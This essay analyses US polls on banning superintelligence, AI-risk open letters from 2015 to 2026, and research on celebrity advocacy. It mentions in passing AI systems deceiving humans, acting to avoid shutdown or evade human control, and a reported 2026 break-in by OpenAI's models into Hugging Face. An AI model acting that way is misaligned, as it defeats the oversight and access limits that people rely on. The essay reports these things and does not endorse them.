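Hardin quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as announcing that "95% of Americans don’t want a race to superintelligence". The 95% is everyone except the 5% who chose the fastest option. It includes the 64% who want superhuman AI never or only after confirmation that it is safe, the 16% whom the pollster called ambiguous, the roughly 11% who are happy with normal business processes, and the roughly 4% who fit no group. About a third of the 95% hadn't asked for a ban or a safety condition.

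Tegmark could reply that he said "race", and that a person who prefers normal business processes is not asking for one. Read literally, his sentence is defensible for some of the 11%. It's harder to defend for people who are ambiguous or unsure, because not choosing an option is different from opposing it. By the same subtraction, one could say that 70% of Americans don't want to ban superintelligence forever. The poll does show that people who want superhuman AI stopped, at least until it is safe, outnumber people who want to go ahead by four to one, which is a strong result even without the 95% figure.

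### The same ban at 63% and at 21%

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute put 1,007 likely voters through a series of forced choices, questions that make the respondent pick between two stated options. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording. Three options appeared in different pairs:

- **No regulation.** AI systems would face no regulatory requirements, and users would carry all responsibility for illegal activity.
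- **Ban.** Building systems more powerful than today's would be illegal "for the time being", until more research proves that they would be safe.
- **Regulatory guardrails.** Developers would have to adopt safety measures and security standards for their most advanced models, including guardrails that stop the models from being used to create bioweapons and from evading human control.

The institute asked about local data centres in the same way, letting respondents choose between banning new ones, allowing them without AI rules, and allowing them with guardrails on the AI systems inside.

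| Choice | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 14% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 19% |
| Guardrails or ban | 66% to 21% | 13% |
| Data centres with guardrails or without AI rules | 73% to 6% | 20% |
| No data centres or data centres without AI rules | 57% to 21% | 22% |
| Data centres with guardrails or no data centres | 47% to 38% | 15% |

Voters backed a ban on more powerful AI by 63% to 17% on one question and rejected one by 66% to 21% on another. Both questions described the ban in almost the same words.

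A voter who likes guardrails best, a ban second and no regulation least would pick the ban in one question and the guardrails in the other without changing her mind. The same people seem to have answered all three questions, so at least 42 in every 100 (63 minus 21) must have chosen the ban against no regulation but not against guardrails. Most of them probably have roughly this ranking, which makes their answers consistent. It would be a mistake to quote either result as "support for a ban" without naming the alternative.

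The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets the 63% as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". That seems right for most of these voters. The result is still somewhat encouraging for campaigners who want to prohibit superintelligence, because the ban in the question is broader than theirs. It would also stop the next ordinary chatbot upgrade, yet only 17% of voters preferred no regulation to this ban.

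The survey doesn't show that only 21% want to prohibit superintelligence, because the ban it offered was so broad. A voter might want the next AI upgrade and still oppose a machine that outperforms everyone. That voter could reasonably choose guardrails in this survey and "never" in the Future of Life Institute's poll.

The guardrails option also has an advantage over real laws, because its description says the guardrails prevent AI from evading human control. People who want superintelligence banned mostly argue that nobody knows how to build such guardrails. A respondent who takes the description at face value can choose both safety and progress, and has little reason to prefer a ban. If the option had noted that experts disagree about whether the guardrails would work, more people would probably have chosen the ban, though I can only guess how many.

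The two questions that offered a ban on more powerful AI describe the options without giving arguments for or against them, although the institute's report describes its central questions as having "the counterargument attached". Several other items in the survey do give supporters and critics a line or two.

The effect was smaller for data centres. Support for banning them locally fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included guardrails, so the ban kept two-thirds of its support, whereas the ban on more powerful AI kept only one-third. One likely reason is that AI safety rules wouldn't address some objections to a nearby data centre, such as its electricity use. The nine-point lead for regulated data centres is also fairly weak evidence. Even if we take the survey's stated margin of 4.2 points at face value, the lead is only just outside what chance could produce.

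Forced-choice questions are useful because they make people weigh one option against another, as lawmakers have to. Their weakness is that the pollster picks the options. Respondents in this survey could not choose guardrails now and a ban on superintelligence later, which might have been a popular answer.

### Agreeing with a statement

The highest figures in the June survey come from a different format, in which respondents read a statement and said whether they agreed. In this format, 82% agreed that AI companies should hold off on smarter-than-human systems until they can show they can control them, while 8% disagreed and 10% weren't sure. Similarly, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch".

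The statement that 82% of respondents agreed with is close to the view of the Future of Life Institute's "not bought in" group, which made up only 64% of adults. The eight months between the polls, or the difference between likely voters and all adults, could explain part of the 18-point gap. Another part is probably acquiescence, the tendency of respondents to agree with whatever statement is read to them. Agreeing is polite, and it takes less time and thought than picking one policy out of five.

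A simple calculation gives a sense of how much acquiescence could matter. Suppose that *a* percent of the sample would agree with any statement at all. Real agreement among everyone else is then:

real agreement = (82 − *a*) / (100 − *a*)

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, can inflate the 82% agreement, but it almost certainly didn't create the majority. If 10% of respondents agree with everything, agreement among the rest is 72 out of 90, or 80%. If 30% do, it is 52 out of 70, or 74%. Agreement among the rest would fall to half only if 64% of the sample agreed with everything, which is hard to believe.

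The more serious problem is that respondents can agree without weighing any drawbacks. The statement doesn't mention lost medical advances, competition with China or who would judge whether a company has demonstrated control. A respondent can agree with it and, a few minutes later, choose guardrails over a ban. Most of those who agreed must have done so, since 82% agreed and 66% chose guardrails.

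Another statement in the survey is flawed because it combines two claims, that there is a serious risk of losing control of powerful AI and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. A person who doubts the risk but wouldn't mind Congress looking into it has no good answer. Some of the 84% who agreed may have accepted only one of the claims.

Pollsters can measure acquiescence directly by giving a random half of the sample the opposite statement, such as that companies should be free to build smarter-than-human AI before they can show that they can control it. If 82% agree with the original and 30% agree with its opposite, some people would agree with either statement.

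### What the 2023 polls already showed

After the first open letter calling for a pause in AI development, YouGov asked about the pause in three different wordings and found support of 58% to 61% and opposition of 19% to 23%. Elsey and Moss repeated the question in April 2023 with 2,444 respondents for the think tank Rethink Priorities, and reported the results in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (2023). They worried about demand effects, which occur when a question hints at the answer the researcher wants. In one version, YouGov had mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, so Elsey and Moss wrote only that "some" had signed and added that other technology leaders disagreed.

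With this wording, 51% supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. Elsey and Moss suggest that their more neutral framing may explain the lower support. That is plausible, but one of YouGov's versions also included a short opposing argument and still found 60% support. The different samples and the neutral answer option could also account for some of the gap.

The same researchers found larger gaps on other questions. They estimated that 70% of adults wanted a federal agency to regulate AI roughly as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Three months earlier, Monmouth University had asked nearly the same question and found 55% in favour. In the Rethink Priorities survey, 48% expected AI to do more good than harm, compared with only 9% in Monmouth's. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which might well make people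 picture something hostile. Yet its respondents were also less keen on regulation, so a frightening description doesn't reliably raise support for rules. Some of these gaps have no obvious explanation.

Offering a middle answer also affects the results. When the AI Policy Institute asked in 2023 whether people preferred to slow AI down or speed it up, 72% chose slowing down and 8% speeding up. The Sentience Institute's survey of the same year also let respondents say that the pace was fine. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 30% did, while 49% said it was too fast. The questions aren't identical, but many people who are fairly content with the current pace will probably choose "slow down" if the only other choice is "speed up".

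The question closest to the current campaign dates from September 2023, when YouGov surveyed 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute. According to Vox, 63% of voters said that regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's figure two years later was 64%, and in June 2026, 63% preferred a ban to no regulation. The three questions were different, so the similar results can't show that opinion has been stable.

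The 2023 poll did mention a drawback of restricting AI. It presented five versions of the argument that America should build advanced AI before China does, and a majority rejected each one. In one version, 67% wanted to restrict how powerful AI models can become even if American companies risked falling behind China, and 14% disagreed. These results make it less likely that the 63% agreed only because the proposal sounded good.

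### Sponsors, volunteers and half-formed opinions

Many of the numbers on banning superintelligence come from organisations with a position on the subject. The Future of Life Institute wants a prohibition, and the headline from its poll supports one. The AI Policy Institute's 2026 report frames its results in favour of mandatory standards over both a ban and no regulation, and its survey finds that voters prefer them too. A sponsor can influence a poll without tampering with the answers, by choosing which options to offer, which answers to group together and which number to put in the press release.

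AI polling has faced this criticism before. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers suspected the existential risk questions in a survey of AI experts were framed to suit a movement that had helped fund the organisation behind it. Suspicion about a funder proves little by itself, so it's more useful to read the questions. The AI Policy Institute deserves credit for publishing all of its wording, including the pairings in which a ban does well.

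A survey whose sponsor isn't campaigning on the issue offers another check. In March and April 2025, the research organisation RAND surveyed 2,000 adults on its own panel. It didn't ask about a ban, but it did ask how important it is to monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, report that 78% rated the importance at 6 or more out of 10, and 48% gave it a 10. The wording encouraged high ratings, because it proposed oversight by "a responsible entity", which few people would object to. Still, the result suggests that advocacy groups didn't invent the demand for oversight.

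The samples are another weakness. The AI Policy Institute's June survey used opt-in panels. So did Elsey and Moss at Rethink Priorities, though they avoided attracting people with a special interest in AI by inviting them to "a survey about current attitudes". The Future of Life Institute's pollster recruited people by text message and through a panel. It describes all respondents as randomly selected, but if the panel consisted of volunteers, the people selected from it were still volunteers.

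Polls that don't sample the public can be much less accurate. When Live Science asked its readers about AI that surpasses human control, 46% of the 1,787 who responded wanted to stop AI development now and another 30% wanted to delay it. In the CBS poll of September 2026, very few people chose to stop AI completely. The Live Science respondents chose to answer a poll under an article about the singularity, so they are not a representative sample of the country.

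Many people have never thought about superintelligence before a pollster brings it up, a problem that better samples wouldn't fix. Elsey and Moss were concerned about "pseudo-opinions", answers people make up on the spot because someone has asked. They found that 72% of adults worried only a little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, though far more supported a pause than opposed it.

The Future of Life Institute's poll contains signs of such answers. In it, 23% of respondents called the potential extinction of humanity a *bad* reason not to develop superhuman AI. Some must have meant that extinction is too unlikely to count. Others may have been confused by the combination of "bad reason" and "not to develop".

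RAND's respondents were sure that someone should oversee powerful AI but much less sure who should. When asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate these systems, they most often chose "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues treat this answer as having no opinion, but it might equally reflect distrust, since few Americans trust either AI companies or politicians on AI.

The Future of Life Institute found some evidence that caution about superhuman AI does not come from ignorance. It scored respondents on their knowledge of AI's current abilities, and 72% of high scorers were not bought into superhuman AI, compared with 49% of low scorers. However, this link is partly a product of the test, because two of the abilities on it were deceiving humans and acting to avoid being shut down. People who already believed that AI does these things scored higher, and they naturally found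 superhuman AI more alarming. By contrast, people who rated themselves as advanced or expert were unusually likely to be bought in.

### Oversight does better than a ban

Defenders of the polls have a good reply to most of these objections, which is that if support for controlling AI were just an effect of wording, some reasonable wording should make it disappear. The AI Policy Institute tried eight questions about federal oversight, five with forced choices and three about a single proposal. Support ranged from 59% to 78%, and oversight won by at least five to two on every question.

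Support was lowest, at 59%, for government testing of advanced models for national security risks. That question included the objections that testing could slow American AI development and give government too much influence over private companies. When respondents had to choose between required and voluntary safety reviews, 65% chose required and 22% voluntary. Wording moved these results by up to 19 points, a large shift, but never came close to reversing them. Elsey and Moss reached a similar conclusion about the pause in 2023, since supporters outnumbered opponents two to one even in their more cautious version.

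The objections in these questions were fairly mild, though. None involved giving up a cure or paying higher prices. Support was lowest for working with other countries on shared safety standards, which 55% supported and 26% opposed. Respondents to that question read that foreign governments could gain influence over US companies while China continued without restrictions. A ban on superintelligence would face a much stronger version of that objection.

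The reply therefore works well for oversight and less well for a ban, because whether a ban wins depends on the alternatives available. The relevant poll number can also change without anyone changing their mind. While the realistic alternative is no binding federal rules, the 63% who prefer a ban are the better guide to what voters would accept, but the 21% would be the better guide if Congress were seriously considering mandatory safety standards.

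## Open letters on AI risk from 2015 to 2026

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute released with its 64% poll, is one of several public letters in which scientists and other well-known people have warned about AI. The five most notable date from January 2015 to July 2026. Their demands ranged from more research to a ban, and who signed depended largely on the demand. The letters received news coverage, but there is little sign that they changed what the public thinks about the danger.

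### How organisers build a statement

Organisers normally settle the text, then privately collect well-known signatories so that the launch itself makes news. The Future of Life Institute circulated its 2015 letter at its first conference, in Puerto Rico, before publishing it. Its 2025 statement had more than 800 signatories on the day it came out, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) appeared at 4:01 a.m. UTC that day, one minute after midnight in Washington, so reporters had probably received the text under embargo.

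A short text is easier to sign because every extra sentence gives someone another reason to refuse. David Krueger, then a professor at Cambridge, proposed a single sentence for the May 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* to draw a broader consensus, and the final text was 22 words long. The pause letter, published two months earlier, was much longer and offered more to dispute. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that it lacked "technical nuance" about where a pause was needed, and that an earlier version had wrongly claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5. But legislators can do very little with a single sentence. In 2015 the organisers avoided this problem by keeping their letter to four paragraphs and putting the detailed research priorities in a separate twelve-page document.

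Making a letter's demand more specific involves a similar trade-off. Fewer people with power over the outcome sign, but everyone can check whether the demand was met. Altman and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed the 22-word statement, which didn't oblige them to do anything. Six months after the pause letter, anyone could see that the companies hadn't paused.

Scientists make an open letter's warning credible, and entertainers bring it an audience. O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, describes the inclusion of the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck as an attempt to appeal to Donald Trump's movement, at a time when Trump's staff were trying to reduce limits on AI. A famous name can also backfire. Elon Musk, the most prominent signatory of the pause letter, was quietly founding his own AI company at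 the time.

The institute published the pause letter a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, and the timing made an abstract demand concrete because the letter asked for a pause on anything more powerful than that model. For the 2025 statement, the institute had a poll ready. Bryson Gillette finished the interviews 17 days before the launch. The poll gave the organisers an answer to anyone who called the signatories an out-of-touch elite, and gave journalists a second story. It was also more relevant than such polls usually are, because public support is one of the statement's two conditions for lifting the ban.

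### Five texts compared

| Text | Demand | Signatories | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research letter, January 2015 | More research on making AI safe and beneficial | Over 150 at first, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many AI researchers | Alarmed and sceptical researchers signed the same text |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Over 30,000, including Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell | No major AI company paused |
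| *Statement on AI Risk*, May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Hundreds, including over 100 AI professors and the heads of three leading AI companies | The British prime minister and the White House commented |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions hold | More than 800 at launch, later over 130,000 | No federal prohibition a year later |
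| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Pacing the development of the most capable AI, as its title indicates | AI company employees | Company heads called for a slowdown in September, for reasons that may not include the letter |

Max Tegmark circulated the 2015 letter to find common ground between researchers who saw superintelligence as a threat to human existence and those, such as Oren Etzioni, who thought one-sided coverage of the risks was giving their field a bad name. Both groups could agree to more research. One signatory, Bart Selman of Cornell University, said the letter's purpose was to get AI researchers to pay more attention to safety, a more modest goal than those of the later letters.

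Critics of the pause letter objected for different reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, wanted an indefinite pause. The AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru called the letter sensationalist and thought it distracted from the harm AI was already doing. Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to pause would solve anything. The blogger thezvi, who is sympathetic to concerns about AI risk, thinks the letter did lasting damage because opponents have used it ever since to mock anyone who worries about future AI, including people who never wanted a pause in 2023. He also thinks it weakened the *Statement on AI Risk*. Others credited the letter with making governments treat AI as more urgent.

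The *Statement on AI Risk* got the warmest official response. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, shared it and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully" at the matter, and the White House press secretary agreed, when asked, that AI's risks had to be mitigated. Some critics suspected that the company heads who signed wanted publicity, or rules that would keep out competitors. The many professors who signed had a less obvious commercial interest.

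*Pacing the Frontier* was signed by people working in the AI industry. They may know about systems that the public hasn't seen, and they put their careers at some risk by signing, so it's difficult to dismiss them as uninformed or as celebrities looking for a cause. Two months later, on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators within AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally, and he committed Anthropic unilaterally to the first of these. Altman agreed and promised to match that commitment, and Musk posted "Dario is right", the news agency ANI reported that month.

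The similar titles make it likely that Amodei knew of the employees' letter, but OpenAI's models had also broken into Hugging Face that summer, which may have mattered more. By contrast, in autumn 2025 Tegmark told O'Brien that he had written to the chief executive of every major American AI developer but didn't expect them to sign, because they were "stuck in this race to the bottom". The company leaders' 2026 request is still much weaker than a prohibition, since a company can slow down and then build superintelligence without the public's consent.

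### The 2025 statement and who signed it

The 30-word *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions are met. Scientists must broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public must strongly support building it. A system that every expert considered safe would therefore still be prohibited if the public didn't want it.

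The preamble, published by the Future of Life Institute, acknowledges that AI tools may bring great health and prosperity, then lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to human extinction. Its stated aim is to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Common knowledge exists when people hold a view, know that others hold it, and know that the others know this too. A congressional aide who privately worries about superintelligence might keep quiet for fear of sounding odd, but find it easier to speak after an admiral and several Nobel laureates have done so.

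News reports date the statement's launch to 22 October 2025. The institute's list of open letters dates the statement to 22 September 2025, and its press release is now dated 27 March 2026.

| Sector | Some of the signatories |
|---|---|
| AI research | Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell |
| Other science and economics | Frank Wilczek, John C. Mather, Daron Acemoğlu |
| Business | Steve Wozniak of Apple, Richard Branson of Virgin |
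| National security | Mike Mullen, former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser |
| Politics | Mary Robinson, former president of Ireland; several British and European parliamentarians |
| Conservative media | Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck |
| Religion | Johnnie Moore, Walter Kim, Paolo Benanti |
| Entertainment and royalty | Stephen Fry, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, will.i.am, Prince Harry and Meghan |

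Several of these people are enthusiastic about AI in general. will.i.am uses it to make music. Moore, an evangelical leader and early Trump supporter, wants companies to quickly develop powerful tools to cure diseases, and objects only to autonomous machines that nobody knows how to control. This distinction between tools and superintelligence recurs in the signatories' comments that Hardin collected. It probably made the coalition possible, because people could sign without opposing a technology they use and like.

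The number of signatures grew quickly. The Daily Beast counted more than 2,000 in its launch coverage, and by 6:10 that evening the Future of Life Institute had announced over 15,000. Turning Point USA, a conservative organisation, reported more than 29,000 soon afterwards, and thezvi found 32,214 when he wrote his post. A newsletter by the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that hosts the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, gave over 50,000. The statement's own website later listed 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The highest count, 134,015, appears beside the statement on a list of letters that the Future of Life Institute has updated since March 2026.

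This last number is large for an open letter, but even if every signatory were an American adult, they would make up only roughly one adult in 2,000. People also choose whether to sign, as Live Science readers chose whether to answer its poll, and nobody records how many saw the statement and decided against it. The total is better evidence of the institute's ability to mobilise supporters than of public opinion.

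### Which names made the headlines

Editors named only a few of the hundreds of signatories, and rarely the computer scientists. Associated Press' *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* (2025) names only the royal couple in its headline. FBC News' *Prince Harry joins call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025), from Fiji, ran under "Entertainment". Il Sole 24 Ore's *Steve Bannon, Meghan Markle and 800 others call for a ban* includes the scientists among the "others". Transformer named Meghan and Bannon with the Pope's adviser on AI, while Bloomberg Law named Hinton alongside Prince Harry.

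Some headlines about the petition named no individual signatories. CBS News emphasized the group's unusual mix in *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now*, and Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) ran with a picture of Prince Harry, will.i.am and Bannon. The Nation Thailand's headline called the whole group "tech leaders", although it included a duke, several clergy and a retired admiral. The Daily Beast, unusually, led with the "godfathers" of AI, Bengio and Hinton.

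O'Brien's article brings the total to ten headlines. Prince Harry or Meghan appears in six, Bannon in three, and Hinton in one. Bengio, whom the institute calls the world's most cited AI scientist, appears in none. These ten headlines aren't a representative sample of the coverage, but they fit the idea that famous people get a statement noticed by readers who would skip an article about computer scientists. Studies of celebrity advocacy can test whether that attention does any good. Seeing Bannon and Meghan on the same letter may also surprise readers only once, so a second letter with the same names would presumably get less coverage.

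### Objections and replies

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, objected that the statement was easy to sign only because it left out how a prohibition would work. He argued that any concrete version "would not feel nice to sign". If one country stops, another can continue, so a ban would need a global body to enforce it, and Ball thought a body strong enough to do this would be dangerously powerful. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

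Several people who support the statement replied to Ball. Tegmark pointed out that campaigners called for a ban on child labour before anyone had legally defined "child" or "labour". The blogger Scott Alexander argued that people can establish that many of them want something before working out how to get it. Others questioned whether a ban needs a single global authority, since governments already ban unsafe technologies without one. Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. He seems right, because a factory inspector can see a child at a machine, whereas a government would have to judge whether a training run might produce something that doesn't exist yet, and trust that other governments were doing the same. The replies show that a vague call can be legitimate, but not that there is a good way to enforce this one.

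Ball was more specifically worried about the "until proven safe" clause. He said he would have stayed silent if the signatories had called for superintelligence never to be built, because he didn't see how existing research could continue under a ban that ends once someone has shown that superintelligence is safe. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed, was surprised, and guessed that the drafters had meant the clause as a concession to people like Ball. thezvi doubts that anyone could prove a superintelligence safe, and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. The statement's condition of "broad scientific consensus" is closer to thezvi's standard than to proof, but scientists might still need to experiment on systems near the forbidden level before they could agree.

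The terms are also vague. In the preamble, superintelligence would "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", but the press release defines it as outperforming all humans at *most* such tasks. If the ban became law, a system that beat everyone at 60% of cognitive tasks would be illegal under the press release's definition but legal under the preamble's. thezvi reads the ban narrowly, as covering any step with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. He adds that the loudest critics don't expect superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own forecasts a reasonable ban would hardly affect AI development in that period.

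Nobody has specified how or in which country to measure "strong public buy-in". If a poll were used, whoever wrote the question could largely decide whether the condition had been met, because support among Americans for some version of a ban has ranged from 21% to 82% depending on the question. A reader of thezvi's blog asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met both conditions. The condition would also give companies a reason to spend heavily on persuasion. Kokotajlo remembers hearing at OpenAI that the company needed to "sell the public on AGI", because otherwise people would be angry and wouldn't let it build the technology.

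Russell has the best-known answer to people who find the demand extreme. He says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers say could well cause human extinction. This fairly describes the first condition, which resembles the rule that a drug company must show its product is safe before selling it. It doesn't fit the second condition, because public consent isn't a safety measure. The text also uses the word "prohibition", and most journalists understandably wrote "ban".

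A duke or an actor has no obvious expertise in controlling AI, but some signatories do have technical knowledge, including the Turing Award winners Hinton and Bengio. Of the five Nobel laureates the organisers advertise, only Hinton won for work related to AI. The celebrities mostly made claims about values, on which they have as much standing as any other citizen. Prince Harry wrote that AI should "serve humanity, not replace it", and Gordon-Levitt wrote that most people don't want AI that grooms children and serves advertisements. Fry also made a disputed technical claim, that superintelligence would by definition be impossible to understand or control, and his signature adds no evidence for it.

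### Whether the letters moved attention or opinion

The institute's newsletter lists coverage of the 2025 statement by the Associated Press, Fox, CNBC, CBS, The Guardian and The Washington Post, among others. The list exaggerates how many newsrooms worked on the story, because CBS and FBC used the same Associated Press wording as O'Brien's article in Fortune. It also covers only a few days, which is too short to show a lasting rise in attention.

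Ten months later, in August 2026, Ipsos (2026) asked 1,215 adults to name the most important problem facing the country. The economy came first with 22%, followed by threats to democracy with 13% and corruption with 11%. AI wasn't among the published categories, and "other" got 7%, so at most about 7% could have named AI itself. Some people who chose the economy may have been thinking of AI's effect on jobs.

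At least one member of Congress signed the statement, according to thezvi. Don Beyer, a Democratic representative from Virginia, urged developers and policymakers to consider the danger. But Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, had recently dismissed the existential risk of AI, and David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" the week before the launch. A year later, Congress had still not agreed on legislation to limit the technology, according to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*.

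Opinion on the central claim of these letters has hardly changed. In a poll published in May 2023, between that year's two letters, 61% of Americans believed that AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). The figure for voters in October 2026 was 62%, although the wording and the population differ slightly, so the match could partly be luck.

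The comparison between August 2025 and October 2026 is better, because the same pollster found roughly the same share both times and the 2025 statement fell in between. The first poll surveyed 4,446 adults, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025), and the second surveyed 3,526 registered voters, according to 聯合新聞網's *對AI疑慮升高？* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. With samples this large, a shift of three or four points would probably have shown up. The statement evidently didn't convert a large number of people, though it may have had a smaller effect, or one that faded, or made people who were already worried care more. The pause letter could have converted a large number in 2023, since the 61% comes from after its publication and there is no earlier reading to compare it with.

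Broader attitudes to AI haven't changed consistently after the letters either. In Gallup's series (2026), they improved after the two letters of 2023 but cooled after the statement of 2025. Given these opposite changes, young adults' growing worry about jobs is a more likely cause of the cooling than the statement.

### Was the rise from 36% to 39% more than noise?

September 2026 looks like a better test, because company leaders were giving the warning themselves and many people heard it. The Straits Times reports that 69% of Americans in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown and more oversight. The interviews ended on 20 September, eight days after Amodei's essay. In that poll, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August.

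To compare two polls, we have to combine their errors. The September sample had 1,277 people, and we can assume about 1,280 in each month:

margin on the change = 1.96 × √( 0.36 × 0.64 / 1,280 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,280 )

The two fractions add up to 0.000366, and the square root of that is 0.0191. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.037, or 3.7 percentage points. The observed change of 3 points is smaller than that, so it could be noise. If nobody's opinion had changed, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 3 points in either direction about 12% of the time.

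The uncertainty is a little greater than this. Reuters gives a margin of 3 points for the September poll, compared with 2.7 from the simple formula, presumably because of weighting and rounding. If the margin on the change is increased by the same proportion, it is about 4.1 points. The published percentages are also rounded, so the measured rise could have been anything from 2 to 4 points.

The polls were too small to show whether opinion changed or stayed the same. By the simple formula, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of nearly 7, and a 7-point rise in a month would be remarkable. Ipsos would have needed to poll around 4,100 people each month to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point rise.

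The fact that 39% was the highest share since March adds little evidence of a change in opinion. If the pollster had asked every month and opinion had never changed, September would still have been the highest of the seven readings about one time in seven.

Even if the rise was real, the company leaders may not have caused it. An Anthropic researcher had publicly quit over fears of extinction that same month, and the Hugging Face break-in was still in the news. The leaders' calls could have directly affected only people who heard about them. If the whole rise came from the 69% who said they had followed the news, it would have to be about 4.3 points in that group. Ipsos could test this by interviewing the same people before and after such an event and comparing those who followed the news with those who didn't. The comparison would be imperfect because the two groups probably differ in other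 ways.

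## What celebrity advocacy does to attention and opinion

Famous signatories got the 2025 superintelligence statement into headlines, but research on other issues is better evidence of what celebrity advocacy does in general than this one case. Celebrities can set off large bursts of news coverage, especially on television, and in experiments they sometimes shift average opinion by about half a point or slightly more on a five-point scale. There is much less evidence that either effect lasts. Most of this research concerns wars, disease, health care and marriage, so it supports only cautious conclusions about AI.

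### Celebrities and politicians competing for coverage

Harvey (2014), in *Celebrity Power*, compared how well celebrities and politicians draw the news media to an issue. He counted the stories that American newspapers and broadcasters ran on the issue each day, usually over about seven weeks. He then marked the days on which a public figure deliberately promoted it, for example by testifying in Congress or giving an interview, and included the following day to allow for a 24-hour news cycle. A regression, which is a statistical method for separating the contributions of several factors, then gave an estimate of the extra stories associated with each person:

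stories that day = usual number + extra for each person active that day or the day before

In March 2012, the actor George Clooney returned from a secret trip to Sudan and testified before Congress. He met President Obama the next day, and the day after that, police arrested him at a protest outside the Sudanese embassy. Clooney's own efforts were associated with about 18 extra broadcast stories a day, and his meeting with Obama with about 66. The meeting fell between the testimony and the arrest, so the second figure doesn't isolate the president's effect on coverage.

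The table gives Harvey's estimates for broadcast news in four episodes. An asterisk marks results that chance could easily have produced.

| Episode | Usual stories a day | Extra with a celebrity | Extra with a political figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan, 2012 | 5.7 | Clooney 17.8 | Obama 3.3* |
| Education in Africa, 2006 | 2.4 | Angelina Jolie 11.6; Jolie with Brad Pitt 54.0 | Laura Bush 6.1* |
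| AIDS in Africa, 2006 | 4.9 | Alicia Keys 38.6; Jolie 9.6; Bono 5.1 | George W. Bush 2.4*; Bill Clinton 4.6* |
| AIDS in Africa, 2003 | 1.4 | Bono 1.7* | Congress 3.7; Colin Powell 4.1; George W. Bush 2.7 |

Some of this coverage had little to do with the cause. Jolie and Pitt's 54 extra stories came when they were in Namibia for the birth of their daughter, and the couple had no detectable effect on newspaper coverage. On the busiest day for Sudan, 94 of 125 broadcast stories were about Clooney's arrest. But the other 31 were more than five times the usual daily number, so the arrest probably drew some attention to Sudan itself.

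The broadcast figures also count local stations' repeats of national stories. Harvey included these on purpose because viewers see the same story several times. Some of the 66 extra stories therefore repeat the same reporting.

In 2003, politicians drew more attention to AIDS than Bono, the singer of the rock band U2, did. The Bush administration ran its own publicity campaign that summer and autumn, with speeches by the president and an address to the United Nations by Powell, his secretary of state. Bono met Bush and gave interviews, but neither produced a clear rise in coverage. Harvey suggests that celebrities struggle to draw attention to a subject when politicians are making a concentrated effort to dominate it. AI in autumn 2026 looks more like this case than like Sudan in 2012, since company heads and the president were already talking about it, and a singer who called for a ban that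 September would have had to compete with them.

### How often celebrities win

To generalise, Harvey combined 88 events and gave each participant a "win" if coverage visibly spiked and the increase was statistically significant. His estimates can be turned into probabilities of a win with the formula:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

Here *s* is the sum of a baseline and the estimated effects of whoever took part. For a celebrity in newspapers, *s* is −3.77 + 2.90, or −0.87, which gives a probability of 30%.

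| Who took part | Broadcast news | US newspapers |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrity only | 73% | 30% |
| Politician only | 45% | 5% |
| Both | 70% | 51% |

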